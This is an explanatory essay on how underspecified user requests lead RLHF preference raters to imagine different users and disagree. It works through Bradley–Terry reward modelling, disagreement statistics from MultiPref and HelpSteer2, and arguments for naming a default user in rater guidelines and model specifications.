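# Underspecified user requests and raters' differing assumptions about the user

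## How preference comparisons work and what raters are not told

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT run on language models, programs that produce text by predicting which words are likely to come next. A model trained only to predict text may respond to a question by carrying on in the style of a web page, so developers train it further. One of their main methods, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses comparisons. A rater reads a request that somebody might send to an assistant, reads two possible answers and picks the better one. The assistant's later behaviour depends on many thousands of these choices.

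Most raters did not write the requests they judge. Many requests are underspecified, meaning they leave out something a good answer depends on, such as who is asking, what for, or how much they already know. The rater has to guess the missing information, and raters who guess differently choose different answers.

### From a comparison to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a model that can follow requests. They then collect human preferences and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Finally, they adjust the first model so that the reward model gives its answers higher scores.

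InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its GPT-3 model, is a well-documented early use of preference comparisons. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers for the model to imitate. For the comparison step, the researchers assembled about 33,000 requests from customers and the contractors. Raters ranked between four and nine machine-written answers to each request. Ranking collects comparisons efficiently, since a ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36. Raters worked from written guidelines that set out what counts as a better answer.

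Each pair yields a preference label, which records that a rater preferred one answer to the other. The label is relative, so both answers may be wrong. Some developers ask raters for finer grades. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale without ties, though developers commonly reduce these grades to a win or loss before training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, treats preference data as judgements that people make under instructions, time pressure and possible ambiguity, unlike the labels in a mathematical dataset.

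The reward model takes in a request and an answer and returns a single number. To connect those numbers with the raters' choices, developers usually borrow the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives each item a hidden strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If each strength is the exponential of a score r, this becomes:

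P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.5 and answer B a score of 0.5, the difference is 1, and the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same prediction. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B, so a label for B narrows the gap between the two scores much more than a label for A widens it.

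In the last step, the assistant answers new requests (about 31,000 for InstructGPT), and the reward model scores the answers without human raters. The training algorithm shifts the assistant towards answers that score well, but penalises it for moving too far from its starting point. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process that also includes practice on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Lambert writes that RLHF mainly influences style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. The asker's identity tends to matter most in these areas.

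In the standard set-up, the reward model receives the request and the answer, but no record of who the rater was or which user the rater had in mind. Researchers use "hidden context" to mean anything that affected a preference label but is absent from the data the reward model receives.

### One request and several imagined askers

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines comparisons from MultiPref, a dataset in which four raters judge every pair of answers. Each rater either declares a tie or picks a winner and marks it as significantly or slightly better. In one request, a user who has overheard the term "Schrodinger's cat" and isn't sure what it means asks for an explanation.

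In a thought experiment by the physicist Erwin Schrödinger, a cat sits in a sealed box with a device that will kill it if a certain atom decays. A literal reading of quantum mechanics seems to leave the cat both alive and dead until somebody looks. The more technical of the two answers in the dataset presents the cat as an illustration of a problem Schrödinger saw in the Copenhagen interpretation, a standard account of what quantum mechanics means. The plainer answer describes the seemingly absurd consequences of applying quantum mechanics.

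Zhang and colleagues, who went through such comparisons by hand to assign causes, attributed the raters' disagreement here to "complexity", their term for answers that assume different levels of expertise in the user. The raters may have pictured different users. One might imagine a teenager who heard the phrase on a television show and would be lost at the words "Copenhagen interpretation", and so choose the plain answer. Another might imagine a new physics student who will need to know what Schrödinger was objecting to, and choose the technical answer. A third might imagine a busy adult who wants two sentences, and choose the shorter answer, perhaps marking the preference as slight. These raters are hypothetical, but none of them has made a mistake, because each is judging the answers for a different reader.

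The clues in the request are useful but don't determine which answer the user wants. Someone who "overheard" a term and is "not sure" about it sounds like a beginner, and a careful rater should take that into account. However, the teenager and the busy adult are both beginners and want different answers, and a physics student could have typed the same words. The MultiPref raters had the same clues and still disagreed.

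Raters sometimes disagree about the task itself. Zhang and colleagues use the term "task underspecification" only for pairs in which the two answers follow different valid readings of the request. Their example is an instruction to pretend to be a server running PostgreSQL, a database program. One answer is a first-person speech about being robust and scalable, and the other prints the program's command prompt and waits for input. The cat request differs because its task is clear but its intended reader is not, though both requests leave out information that would have settled the choice.

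Such disagreements are common where several raters judge the same pair, but they would not show up in many training sets. Ouyang and colleagues had a single contractor label most of their comparisons to save money. If only one rater judged the cat request, the data would show which answer won but not the rater's guess about the teenager or the student.

### What a request can leave out

In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) sorted requests from five collections used to test language models and distinguished four kinds of underspecified request. Open-ended requests are by far the most common kind. The authors contrast all four with closed-ended questions, such as asking for the capital of France.

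| Kind of request | What the author has left open | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | Essential information, without which no useful answer is possible | "What is the best team in the league?" |
| Ambiguous | Which of several meanings applies | "What is a transformer?" |
| Subjective | The opinions or values on which the answer turns | "Who is the greatest philosopher from the 20th century?" |
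| Open-ended | Which of many acceptable detailed answers would serve | "Can you summarize recent work on mRNAs?" |

The kinds overlap. The question about the best team is both incomplete and subjective, since people who know which league it concerns may still rank the teams differently. The meaning of the cat request is clear, but the request is open-ended because a good explanation could be two sentences or two pages long.

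Malaviya and colleagues also list facts that tend to be missing from requests, without claiming that the list is exhaustive. Some concern the user's expertise, location, age, profession, cultural background and fluency in the language. Others concern the answer's length, format, level of detail, purpose and audience. For the cat request, the important gaps are expertise, length and purpose. Location hardly matters there, but it matters a great deal when someone asks about trends in house prices.

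A wrong guess about the cat gives the reader a dull or baffling paragraph, but other gaps are more serious. Malaviya and colleagues give the example of "Is coffee good for you?", to which an assistant might reply by mentioning antioxidants and mental alertness. That answer would be unacceptable for people with certain health conditions, and one of the follow-up questions they propose is whether the user has hypertension. A rater who pictures a healthy adult could prefer the answer in good faith. Another of their examples is the question of how long a child will take to speak with therapy, where a useful reply depends on the child's age, the diagnosis and the frequency of the sessions.

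A user's purpose can be just as hard to guess. Early in the InstructGPT project, Ouyang and colleagues asked raters whether an answer was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text.

Sometimes the information missing from a request does not exist yet. Malaviya and colleagues note that people write short requests to save time, but also because they are unsure what they need. Someone who asks about "Schrodinger's cat" after overhearing the phrase may not know how much physics they want in the answer until they read one.

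### Why revising the guidelines does not remove the problem

Developers naturally respond to disagreement among raters by improving the guidelines, and the way they buy data encourages this. Lambert describes long instruction documents full of corner cases, and contracts under which a vendor delivers comparisons in weekly batches, typically over six weeks, with the early weeks set aside for calibration. Between batches, the developers can see where raters diverge and write a new rule. This resolves much of the disagreement. For example, if raters split over whether a short factual answer should have headings and bullet points, a sentence in the guidelines can settle it.

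Ouyang and colleagues trained their raters, wrote detailed instructions and answered questions in a shared chat room. They asked raters to try to infer what the writer of each request intended, and to skip requests where the task was very unclear. The raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The researchers considered this quite high for such a complex task, and it matches the rate at which researchers agreed with one another in an earlier project on summaries. The figure does not separate disagreement caused by carelessness, taste and missing information, so it does not show how much of it better instructions could have removed. Ouyang and colleagues also acknowledged that their raters had not written the requests and could misunderstand what the writers meant, an error that instructions do not remove.

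Suppose the developers now tell raters to assume the asker is a curious adult with no training in physics whenever a request doesn't reveal the asker's expertise. All three imagined raters switch to the plain answer, and agreement rises. The label now records which answer suits such an adult, but it is still just as uncertain whether the person who wrote the request was one. If she was the physics student, all three raters are wrong about her, and no measure of agreement between them will reveal the error.

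*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) separates three roles that raters can play. They can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide, provide evidence about some fact, or, if they represent the wider population, hold some authority to decide how a system should behave. A rule about whom to assume sent a request belongs with the first role, because it is a policy decision that the designers are entitled to make, and they can check raters' work against answers they have labelled themselves. Who actually sent the cat request is a question of fact. Coyne argues that evidence about a fact typically requires some credential, such as first-hand knowledge or expertise, and neither the raters nor the designers who write their guidelines have one here. A representative panel with real authority could decide how assistants should treat strangers, but it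 could not discover who a particular stranger was.

When an unknown person sends the assistant a single underspecified request, the assistant knows no more about the user than the rater did, so a label based on a sensible assumption may be the best guide available. This is a strong argument for using such labels, but it is weaker when the assistant can ask a question before answering or already has information about the user from earlier conversations.

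Four approaches to the problem have emerged. Developers can define a default user in the guidelines, so that every rater judges the cat answers for the same imagined person. They can have raters reward clarifying questions, such as how much physics the user knows, when a request leaves out something important. They can have the person who wrote the request compare the answers, since she knows why she asked. Or they can state a context for each judgement, for instance that a first-year physics student wants a paragraph for her notes, and give it to both the rater and the reward model.

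## How often missing information splits raters

The value of each approach depends on how often missing information changes which answer a rater picks. Zhang and colleagues give figures for MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets in which several people judged every pair of answers.

### Disagreement in two datasets

MultiPref contains about 10,000 pairs of answers, each rated by four people from a pool of 189 on Prolific, a website for paid research participants. HelpSteer2 contains about 12,000 pairs, each rated by three to five people from a pool of roughly 1,000 workers in the United States. HelpSteer2's raters scored each answer separately for helpfulness from 1 to 5, so Zhang and colleagues inferred preferences from the scores. They counted a gap of one point as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one. Most requests in both datasets came from real conversations with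 assistants.

Raters diverged on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, meaning that they preferred different answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. They significantly preferred opposite answers on 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

These rates partly reflect how developers collected and cleaned the data. The public release of HelpSteer2 leaves out pairs with high disagreement, which Zhang and colleagues put back. A dataset with fewer raters per pair would also show fewer splits, even if its raters disagreed just as much. For example, if each rater independently has an 80% chance of choosing answer A, two raters will choose different answers 32% of the time, but a group of four will include both choices 59% of the time.

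Raw agreement is also hard to interpret because raters who choose at random will sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means that raters agree no more often than they would by chance, and a kappa of 1 means that they always agree. Two raters who each choose A half the time will agree on 50% of pairs by chance. If they agree on 73%, as InstructGPT's raters did, kappa is (0.73 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.46.

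For graded judgements, Zhang and colleagues used a weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two grades. On a five-step scale, neighbouring grades incur a penalty of 1 and opposite ends a penalty of 16. Kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the actual penalty to the penalty expected by chance. Kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, so the actual penalties were about 73% and 61% of those expected by chance.

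In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) recommend a different statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, when different people judge different items, as happened here. They also warn against pursuing agreement for its own sake. In one UCLA project, researchers who focused on getting coders to agree about violence on television ended up putting *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

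### Causes of the splits

Kappa measures how much raters disagree but doesn't explain why. To find out, Zhang and colleagues took 100 random diverging pairs from each dataset and developed a list of ten causes. Three of the researchers then coded 50 new pairs from each dataset to see whether they would assign the same causes.

| Cause | What the raters disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
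| Task underspecification | Which valid reading of the request to follow | 20% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much expertise to assume in the user | 10% | 10% |
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Whether and how to use lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Which piece of creative writing is better | 14% | 22% |
| Errors | Whether an answer is wrong, or how much the mistake matters | 14% | 24% |
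| Safety | Whether a safety concern justifies refusing | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether the assistant should say it can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Comply or refuse | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
| Two refusals | Which way of refusing is better | 20% | 0% |

A pair could have several causes, so the shares add up to about 160% in each dataset. The mix of causes depends on which requests a dataset contains. MultiPref includes requests from a collection Anthropic built to train models to be harmless, which probably explains why refusals are so prominent there.

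The shares in the table apply only to the diverging pairs. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverged, and task underspecification was a cause in 20% of those, or about 8% of all pairs. In HelpSteer2, 24% diverged, and underspecification was a cause in 22% of those, or about 5% of all pairs. Complexity also involves missing information about the user. Pairs with either cause make up at most 12% of all pairs in MultiPref and 8% in HelpSteer2, and less if the two causes sometimes occurred together.

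These estimates are rough. Zhang and colleagues don't state whether the shares come from the 100 pairs, the 50 pairs or both. The 95% confidence interval for MultiPref's 20% is about 13% to 29% if it came from 100 pairs, and 11% to 33% if it came from 50. With the smaller sample, task underspecification could plausibly affect 4% to 13% of all MultiPref pairs and 3% to 8% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

The coders also disagreed with one another. Their kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2, which is moderate agreement, but two coders counted as agreeing only if they chose exactly the same set of causes. When Zhang and colleagues gave partial credit for overlapping sets, using Krippendorff's alpha, agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62.

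Zhang and colleagues found a similar share in a separate check of WildBench, a benchmark of real requests. They trained a model to predict disagreement, used it to find the 50 most divisive requests, and attributed the disagreement to task underspecification in eight of them (16%).

Verbosity is the most common cause of disagreement and the hardest to interpret. Zhang and colleagues class it as a matter of style, in which raters mostly follow their own tastes. In their example, a user asks, "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?" One answer is a 356-word discussion of factors to consider, and the other is a 53-word reply that it depends on the individual. A rater who chose the short answer may dislike long answers in general, or may have thought this user wanted a quick opinion. The user also didn't mention who the necklace was for, and knowing that might have made a shorter, more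 useful answer possible.

Malaviya and colleagues include length and level of detail among the facts that requests leave out. If they are right, some splits over verbosity come from guesses about the user. If all of them did, and none overlapped with the other two causes, missing information would affect up to 27% of MultiPref comparisons and 18% of HelpSteer2 comparisons. The true figures are probably well below these limits, because some raters just prefer shorter answers. Looking at each rater's choices across many requests would help separate the two explanations. A rater who always picks the short answer probably prefers short answers, but one who picks it only when the user seems to be in a hurry is probably guessing what the user needs.

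### Why open requests often produce agreement

These shares look small compared with the number of underspecified requests. Malaviya and colleagues drew 2,500 of their 3,580 requests from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labelled 76% of the requests open-ended, 19% subjective, 18% incomplete and 2% ambiguous, and some requests received more than one label.

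The researchers then asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro whether each request needed more context. All three models marked 1,881 requests, or 53%, as needing it. This was a low bar, since the instructions asked whether context would be "helpful" for giving a useful response. The models also wrote follow-up questions for these requests, and 251 people reviewed the questions for 154 of them. The reviewers judged about three-quarters of the questions important, which suggests that many of the gaps are real but doesn't test whether GPT-4o sorted the requests correctly.

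The two studies differ partly because Zhang and colleagues use "task underspecification" narrowly. If an open-ended request produces one long answer and one short one, they count the raters' disagreement under verbosity.

A missing fact splits raters only when it affects which answer is better and the raters guess differently about it. In the cat example from MultiPref, raters who imagined a teenager and those who imagined a physics student would have had little to disagree about if both answers had been plain and short. They would also have agreed if one answer had contained an obvious mistake, because a wrong explanation is bad for both readers.

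Missing information can be common and still split raters on few comparisons. Suppose 53% of requests leave out something that matters, the two answers differ on it in 40% of those cases, and raters guess differently in 40% of the cases where they do. Missing information would then split raters on 0.53 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 8% of comparisons. The two 40% figures are invented for illustration.

The number of splits also understates how often missing information affects the labels, because it leaves out wrong guesses that all the raters share.

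### Splits with other causes

Some disagreements have nothing to do with missing information. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) surveys research on people who rate online comments as toxic or harmless. It separates disagreements that more information would reduce from those that would remain because raters hold different beliefs. In the first group, it distinguishes comments that are hard to understand without their background from comments whose background raters fill in differently. For example, a rater who assumes that a rude comment was a reply to an insult may not consider it toxic. Raters who imagine different users disagree in a very similar way. The survey lists careless mistakes separately, as a form of randomness.

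*Beyond Consensus*, a 2026 survey of research on rater disagreement, notes that ambiguous language can produce disagreements that follow raters' backgrounds. This may be because people fill gaps with what is familiar to them. A doctor who reads a vague medical question may imagine a colleague asking it, while a parent may imagine another parent. So when groups of raters disagree, the cause may be their guesses about the user as well as their values.

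Other labels may record no preference at all. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on decades of research showing that people often answer survey questions on which they have no opinion. They looked for the same effect in PRISM, a dataset of ratings from about 1,500 people in 75 countries, and found 44 cases in which a rater had scored the same exchange more than once and the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One rater gave a simple reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

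Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 cases by cause:

- In 25 cases, the rater seemed to have no real preference.
- In 14, the rater seemed to have formed a preference on the spot, and different considerations came to mind each time.
- In four, the rating process had failed, for example because the rater had not read the answer carefully.
- In one, the rater seemed to have a real but unsettled opinion.

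Ghafouri and colleagues looked only at cases where the scores had already changed, so these proportions do not describe preference labels in general. In the wider PRISM data, raters gave conflicting scores to about 20% of near-identical pairs. The researchers also accept that many comparisons probably rest on stable preferences, especially those between a clearly better and a clearly worse answer.

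Ghafouri and colleagues argue that carelessness doesn't explain the inconsistencies, because they persisted among raters who passed attention checks, and raters' demographic and psychological traits barely predicted them. The inconsistencies also didn't cancel out. In PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful requests are, the less consistent raters gave scores about 13 points lower on average, and removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests.

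Repeated ratings can therefore identify some labels that carry no information, but they are a poor test of whether a rater was guessing about the user. A rater who always imagines a beginner will give the same answer every time and look reliable. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation for raters who each interpret "helpful" consistently but differently from one another. Missing information can also cause a change in ratings that is attributed to something else. One rater scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54. The researchers suggest that the reply seemed balanced at first and evasive later, but the rater might instead have pictured a worried parent the first time and a fan the second.

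### Evidence from newer models

The answers in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 come from older models, but researchers still use both datasets to study disagreement. For example, *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) combines them with two newer collections, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM.

Studies of newer models suggest that raters still disagree. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), raters compared pairs of stories written by leading models, and their agreement was barely above chance (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.070). Yet for six of the seven raters, the overall choice closely followed a particular quality of the story, such as its clarity or emotional immediacy. The study attributes the disagreement to raters giving different weight to these qualities, and notes that the stories in each pair were closely matched. As models make fewer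 obvious mistakes, raters' tastes and guesses may decide more comparisons.

Experts can also disagree in ways that more information about the user may not resolve. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), which examined how mental-health experts judged the safety of AI systems, attributes their disagreements to different professional frameworks. Two clinicians with full information about a patient may still recommend different treatments.

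Some splits also overstate disagreement, because raters who must choose a winner may have found either answer acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people in Malaysia to mark each of three answers as acceptable or unacceptable. Each of the 107 requests had three raters, and on 79% of the requests at least two answers were each accepted by two or more raters. The paper gives the example of a question about when Malaysia became independent, which could refer to 1957, when Malaya gained independence, or 1963, when Malaya joined with other territories to form Malaysia.

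The 79% figure is weaker evidence of shared approval than it appears. Participants accepted about 65% of answers. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, at least two answers would have passed the same test on about 80% of the requests. The study shows that people often accept more than one answer, but not that they agree about which answers are acceptable. The researchers chose topics on which cultural or religious background was likely to matter, so the results may not apply to everyday requests.

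### Testing whether a missing fact caused a split

Researchers can test whether missing information caused a split by showing raters the same two answers again and telling them the missing fact. If the split disappears, the missing fact was probably the cause. If it remains, raters may have different tastes or values, or may not have been paying attention.

The experiment needs two controls. Some raters should judge the pair again without the extra fact, because people sometimes change their answers anyway. The researchers should also vary the fact. For the cat request, they could tell one group that the user is 13 and another that the user is a first-year physics student. If uncertainty about the user's expertise caused the split, the first group should settle on the plain answer and the second on the technical one. If both settle on the plain answer, something else probably changed their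 minds. For example, the extra instructions may have made them read more carefully.

Any remaining split is harder to interpret, because raters may not know how to judge on behalf of the person described. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) found that human raters agreed on 94% of comparisons for ordinary requests but only 40% for requests that researchers had tailored to a particular user. The sample was tiny, and the reported margin for the 40% figure was plus or minus 43 points. The tailored requests often came with longer answers and more requirements to check, and raters had to take the viewpoint of someone whose preferences they might not share. The study also doesn't isolate the effect of knowing the user, because the requests changed too.

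Malaviya and colleagues came closer to this experiment. They gave raters invented details about the user, and agreement among human raters rose by roughly 3 to 9 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues ran no such test and assigned causes by reading the comparisons. Their figures of 8% and 5% therefore estimate how often a careful reader would attribute a disagreement to an underspecified task. Some of those raters might still have disagreed if they had known what the user meant.

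## The case for writing a default user into the guidelines

One argument for naming a default user in the guidelines is that the developer can't avoid choosing one.

Suppose 1,000 people send the cat request in the same words, each in a new conversation. The assistant has no other information about them, so it can't give the teenagers one answer and the physics students another. Its wording may vary between conversations, but not according to who is asking. In effect, the developer chooses one way of answering all 1,000 people. If the guidelines don't name a user, that choice depends on which readers the raters happened to imagine.

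Raters may not notice that they are guessing about the user. When Ouyang and colleagues surveyed their raters, all 19 who replied agreed that the instructions made their task clear. Contractors marked only 7.9% of the requests in the training comparisons as ambiguous. Yet raters on the project chose different answers about 27% of the time.

A shared default user makes labels more consistent. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if raters picture different users and 60% of them choose the plain answer, the reward model learns a gap of ln(0.60/0.40), or about 0.41, between the two answers' scores. It would learn the same gap if every rater pictured the same user and found the answers almost equally good for her. If raters share a default user and 95% of them choose the plain answer, the gap rises to about 2.94, and training pushes the assistant much harder towards plain explanations.

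Research on other labelling tasks suggests that raters want this guidance. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) notes that developers rarely give raters much context. It cites a survey of workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, in which more than half wanted more context and over two-thirds thought it would help to know the purpose of the labelling. It also cites a study of machine translation in which detailed instructions raised agreement. The effect may be smaller for chat, because chat raters usually have no source text to check their work against, as translation raters do.

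Users benefit too, if they know what the default is. A physics student who knows that the assistant assumes no knowledge of physics can add "I'm studying physics" to her request. If the assumption shifts unpredictably, she has to describe herself every time in case it matters.

*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes a similar argument for the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI calls defaults the assistant's "best guess" when nobody has stated a preference, and argues that they let people predict how the assistant will behave without writing detailed instructions. Publishing the defaults helps people tell whether a surprising answer is a mistake or a policy, and means the company has to make any change openly.

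OpenAI argues that even a more capable model would need a default, because the assistant sees only the current interaction and rarely knows the user's full situation or what she will do with the answer. Greater intelligence doesn't supply facts missing from the request. OpenAI also argues that intelligence alone can't decide which trade-offs to make between values. For example, a developer has to decide how much to inconvenience most users to protect a few.

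### Four kinds of default user

Developers can define the default user in at least four ways, which don't always favour the same answer.

The simplest default is to have raters put themselves in the user's place. For borderline cases, Ouyang and colleagues told raters to ask which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help them with the task. Raters can do this without guessing about a stranger, but it doesn't settle the cat comparison, because raters may prefer the technical answer or the plain one depending on whether they have studied physics.

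If the guidelines don't specify a default user, the user that raters assume depends on whom the developer hires. Of the 19 raters who answered the InstructGPT survey, 17 had at least an undergraduate degree and 14 were under 35. If raters like these choose the responses they would want themselves, the default user becomes a young graduate without anyone having decided that.

A developer can instead describe a typical user. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), since replaced, told models to assume in general that users have goals and preferences like those of "an average, reasonable human being". Most raters who applied this to the cat request would probably picture an adult who has never studied quantum mechanics, and choose the plain answer. However, OpenAI's phrase describes what users want but not what they know, so a guideline for raters would also need to cover the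 typical user's knowledge.

A third approach is to judge the request as written. Ouyang and colleagues told raters that a helpful answer doesn't assume extra context unless the task implies it. If a user pastes in an email and asks for a polite reply, the assistant shouldn't say that the user is busy this week but free next weekend, but it can make up details for an email to Socrates. The same instructions told raters not to assume that "football" means American football or that "the president" is the president of the United States.

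A rater who reads the cat request literally would prefer the plain answer, because nothing in the request suggests that the user knows the Copenhagen interpretation. A stricter rater might object that the user set no limit on difficulty, and judge the two answers on accuracy alone. Ouyang and colleagues also told raters to value an answer to the question the user meant to ask, even if the user had asked it badly. Raters have to make assumptions about the user to follow that instruction, so a literal rule reduces the guessing but doesn't eliminate it.

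The fourth approach is to consider everyone who might plausibly have sent the request. In OpenAI's example, someone asks whether the tooth fairy is real. A plain "no" would be fine for a typical user, who is an adult, but OpenAI classes it as a violation, partly because the user might be a parent with a child listening. It prefers a reply saying that some people believe in the tooth fairy and some don't, and that what matters is the feeling of finding a surprise in the morning. OpenAI applies similar reasoning to assistants that carry out tasks. If a user's preferences remain unclear, the assistant should make reasonable assumptions that would lead to acceptable results across plausible scenarios.

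The cat comparison shows how raters could weigh different users. Suppose a reader with no physics would score the plain answer 8 out of 10 and the technical answer 2, and a physics student would score them 5 and 9. If a share s of the senders are physics students, the average scores are:

Plain answer: 8(1 − s) + 5s = 8 − 3s

Technical answer: 2(1 − s) + 9s = 2 + 7s

The technical answer scores higher only if more than 60% of the senders are physics students, which seems unlikely among people who have just overheard the phrase. With these invented scores, the plain answer is the better choice by this method, as it is by the typical-user method.

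Picturing only the typical user can give a different result from weighing all likely users when a minority has much more to lose. For the question "Is coffee good for you?", the typical user is a healthy adult who might find a warning about high blood pressure slightly tedious. Suppose the warning makes the answer 1 point worse for each healthy reader and 20 points better for each reader with high blood pressure. The warning is then worth including if more than 1 in 21 readers, or about 5%, have the condition. High blood pressure is much more common than that among adults, but a rater who pictures only the typical user would leave the warning out.

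Considering every possible user is also difficult, because raters must estimate how many users of each kind there are and how much each would lose. Two raters may agree that students and teenagers both send the cat request but disagree about the proportions. The developer can reduce this disagreement by giving the proportions in the guidelines, if it has some evidence for them.

### Rules for raters and rules for models

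Ouyang and colleagues wrote instructions that raters had to follow. The published excerpt comes from the final evaluations of the models, not from the collection of training labels, and the instructions changed over the project. Raters put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the model should behave, but OpenAI writes that the document is mainly for people and doesn't cover the whole training process or every internal policy. Its phrase about an average, reasonable human being is therefore not evidence that OpenAI's raters received the same instruction. However, the published default user and the one in the raters' instructions should match. If a company publishes one default user and its raters reward answers for another, training will pull the model away from the published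 behaviour, and critics will be arguing about an assumption that the raters never used.

The Model Spec also distinguishes defaults by how easily a user can change them. Under the October 2025 version, users could override a "guideline" without mentioning it. In OpenAI's example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly allowed it to swear. Users can override other defaults, such as truthfulness and objectivity, only with an explicit instruction. A default about expertise should be a guideline, because users show what they know through their wording far more often than they state it.

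OpenAI has revised its advice on unclear requests several times. The first version, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discussed in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, had the heading "Ask clarifying questions when necessary". The February 2025 version, which he covered in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, changed it to "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". By October 2025, OpenAI had added "Consider uncertainty" to the start.

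Stating an assumption lets a user see the default when it affects the response. In an example from the October 2025 version, a user asks the assistant to plan and book a business trip to London. The assistant replies that it will assume the user prefers non-stop flights, and asks for corrections before booking anything. Similarly, an assistant could begin its answer to the cat request by saying it assumes the user has no background in physics.

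The newest version of OpenAI's Model Spec gives fixed defaults a smaller role. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, announced that OpenAI had reorganised the document around five values so that models can use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI also removed most of its detailed style guidance, on the grounds that preferences vary with language, culture and the individual, and that a user's feedback and context are the evidence of what that user prefers.

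This concession is significant because verbosity and format were among the most common causes of diverging preferences in Zhang and colleagues' figures, and OpenAI has now withdrawn most of its detailed public guidance on style. Infobae describes an example in which the model compares job offers using a priority the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it makes the assumption visible and lets the user correct it. That works well when the user has a history with the assistant, but a new user has none, and the assistant still has to choose a length and format for its answer. It will therefore have a default style whether or not OpenAI publishes one, and people can criticise that default more easily if it is published.

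The update may change little in practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judges the new version similar to the old one in both philosophy and practice. OpenAI is not the only company that publishes its principles. The broadcaster CNA, in *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, compares the update with Anthropic's use of a written constitution to guide its models. CNA also reports that OpenAI admits its current models don't yet fully reflect the new document.

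### A sample rule and two revisions

An invented rule for raters shows how a default user works in practice and where it runs into trouble. The first version is short:

> If a request doesn't reveal who is asking, assume an intelligent adult without specialist knowledge of the subject. Choose the answer that would be more useful to this person.

A default user who is an intelligent adult settles the cat comparison in favour of the plain answer. The word "intelligent" also discourages raters from rewarding condescending answers. The rule doesn't help much with the comparison about gold and silver necklaces, because an intelligent adult might want either the short answer or the long one.

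Specialists cause the first serious problem. Suppose a user asks how to lower the fillfactor on a PostgreSQL table that receives heavy updates. (The fillfactor controls how tightly the database packs its data.) One rater follows the rule rigidly and prefers an answer that begins by explaining what a table is. Another decides that the request has already revealed an expert, so the rule doesn't apply. The developer adds an exception:

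> If the user uses technical terms correctly or gives details that only a practitioner would know, assume that level of expertise. Don't count a term that the user is asking you to explain.

Both raters now prefer the answer written for a database administrator. The second sentence keeps raters from mistaking a puzzled beginner for a physicist because the request mentions "Schrodinger's cat".

But the exception creates new mistakes. A patient might write, "My eGFR is 58. Should I worry?" eGFR is an estimate of how well the kidneys are working, and the patient may have copied it from a lab report without understanding it. Under the new rule, a rater could reasonably prefer an answer written for doctors. The opposite mistake happens when a physicist types a short, careless question and gets a beginner's explanation. An expert can skim a simple answer, so this is usually less serious than giving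 a frightened patient a technical answer they may misread. The developer might therefore require stronger signs of expertise for medical questions than for questions about databases.

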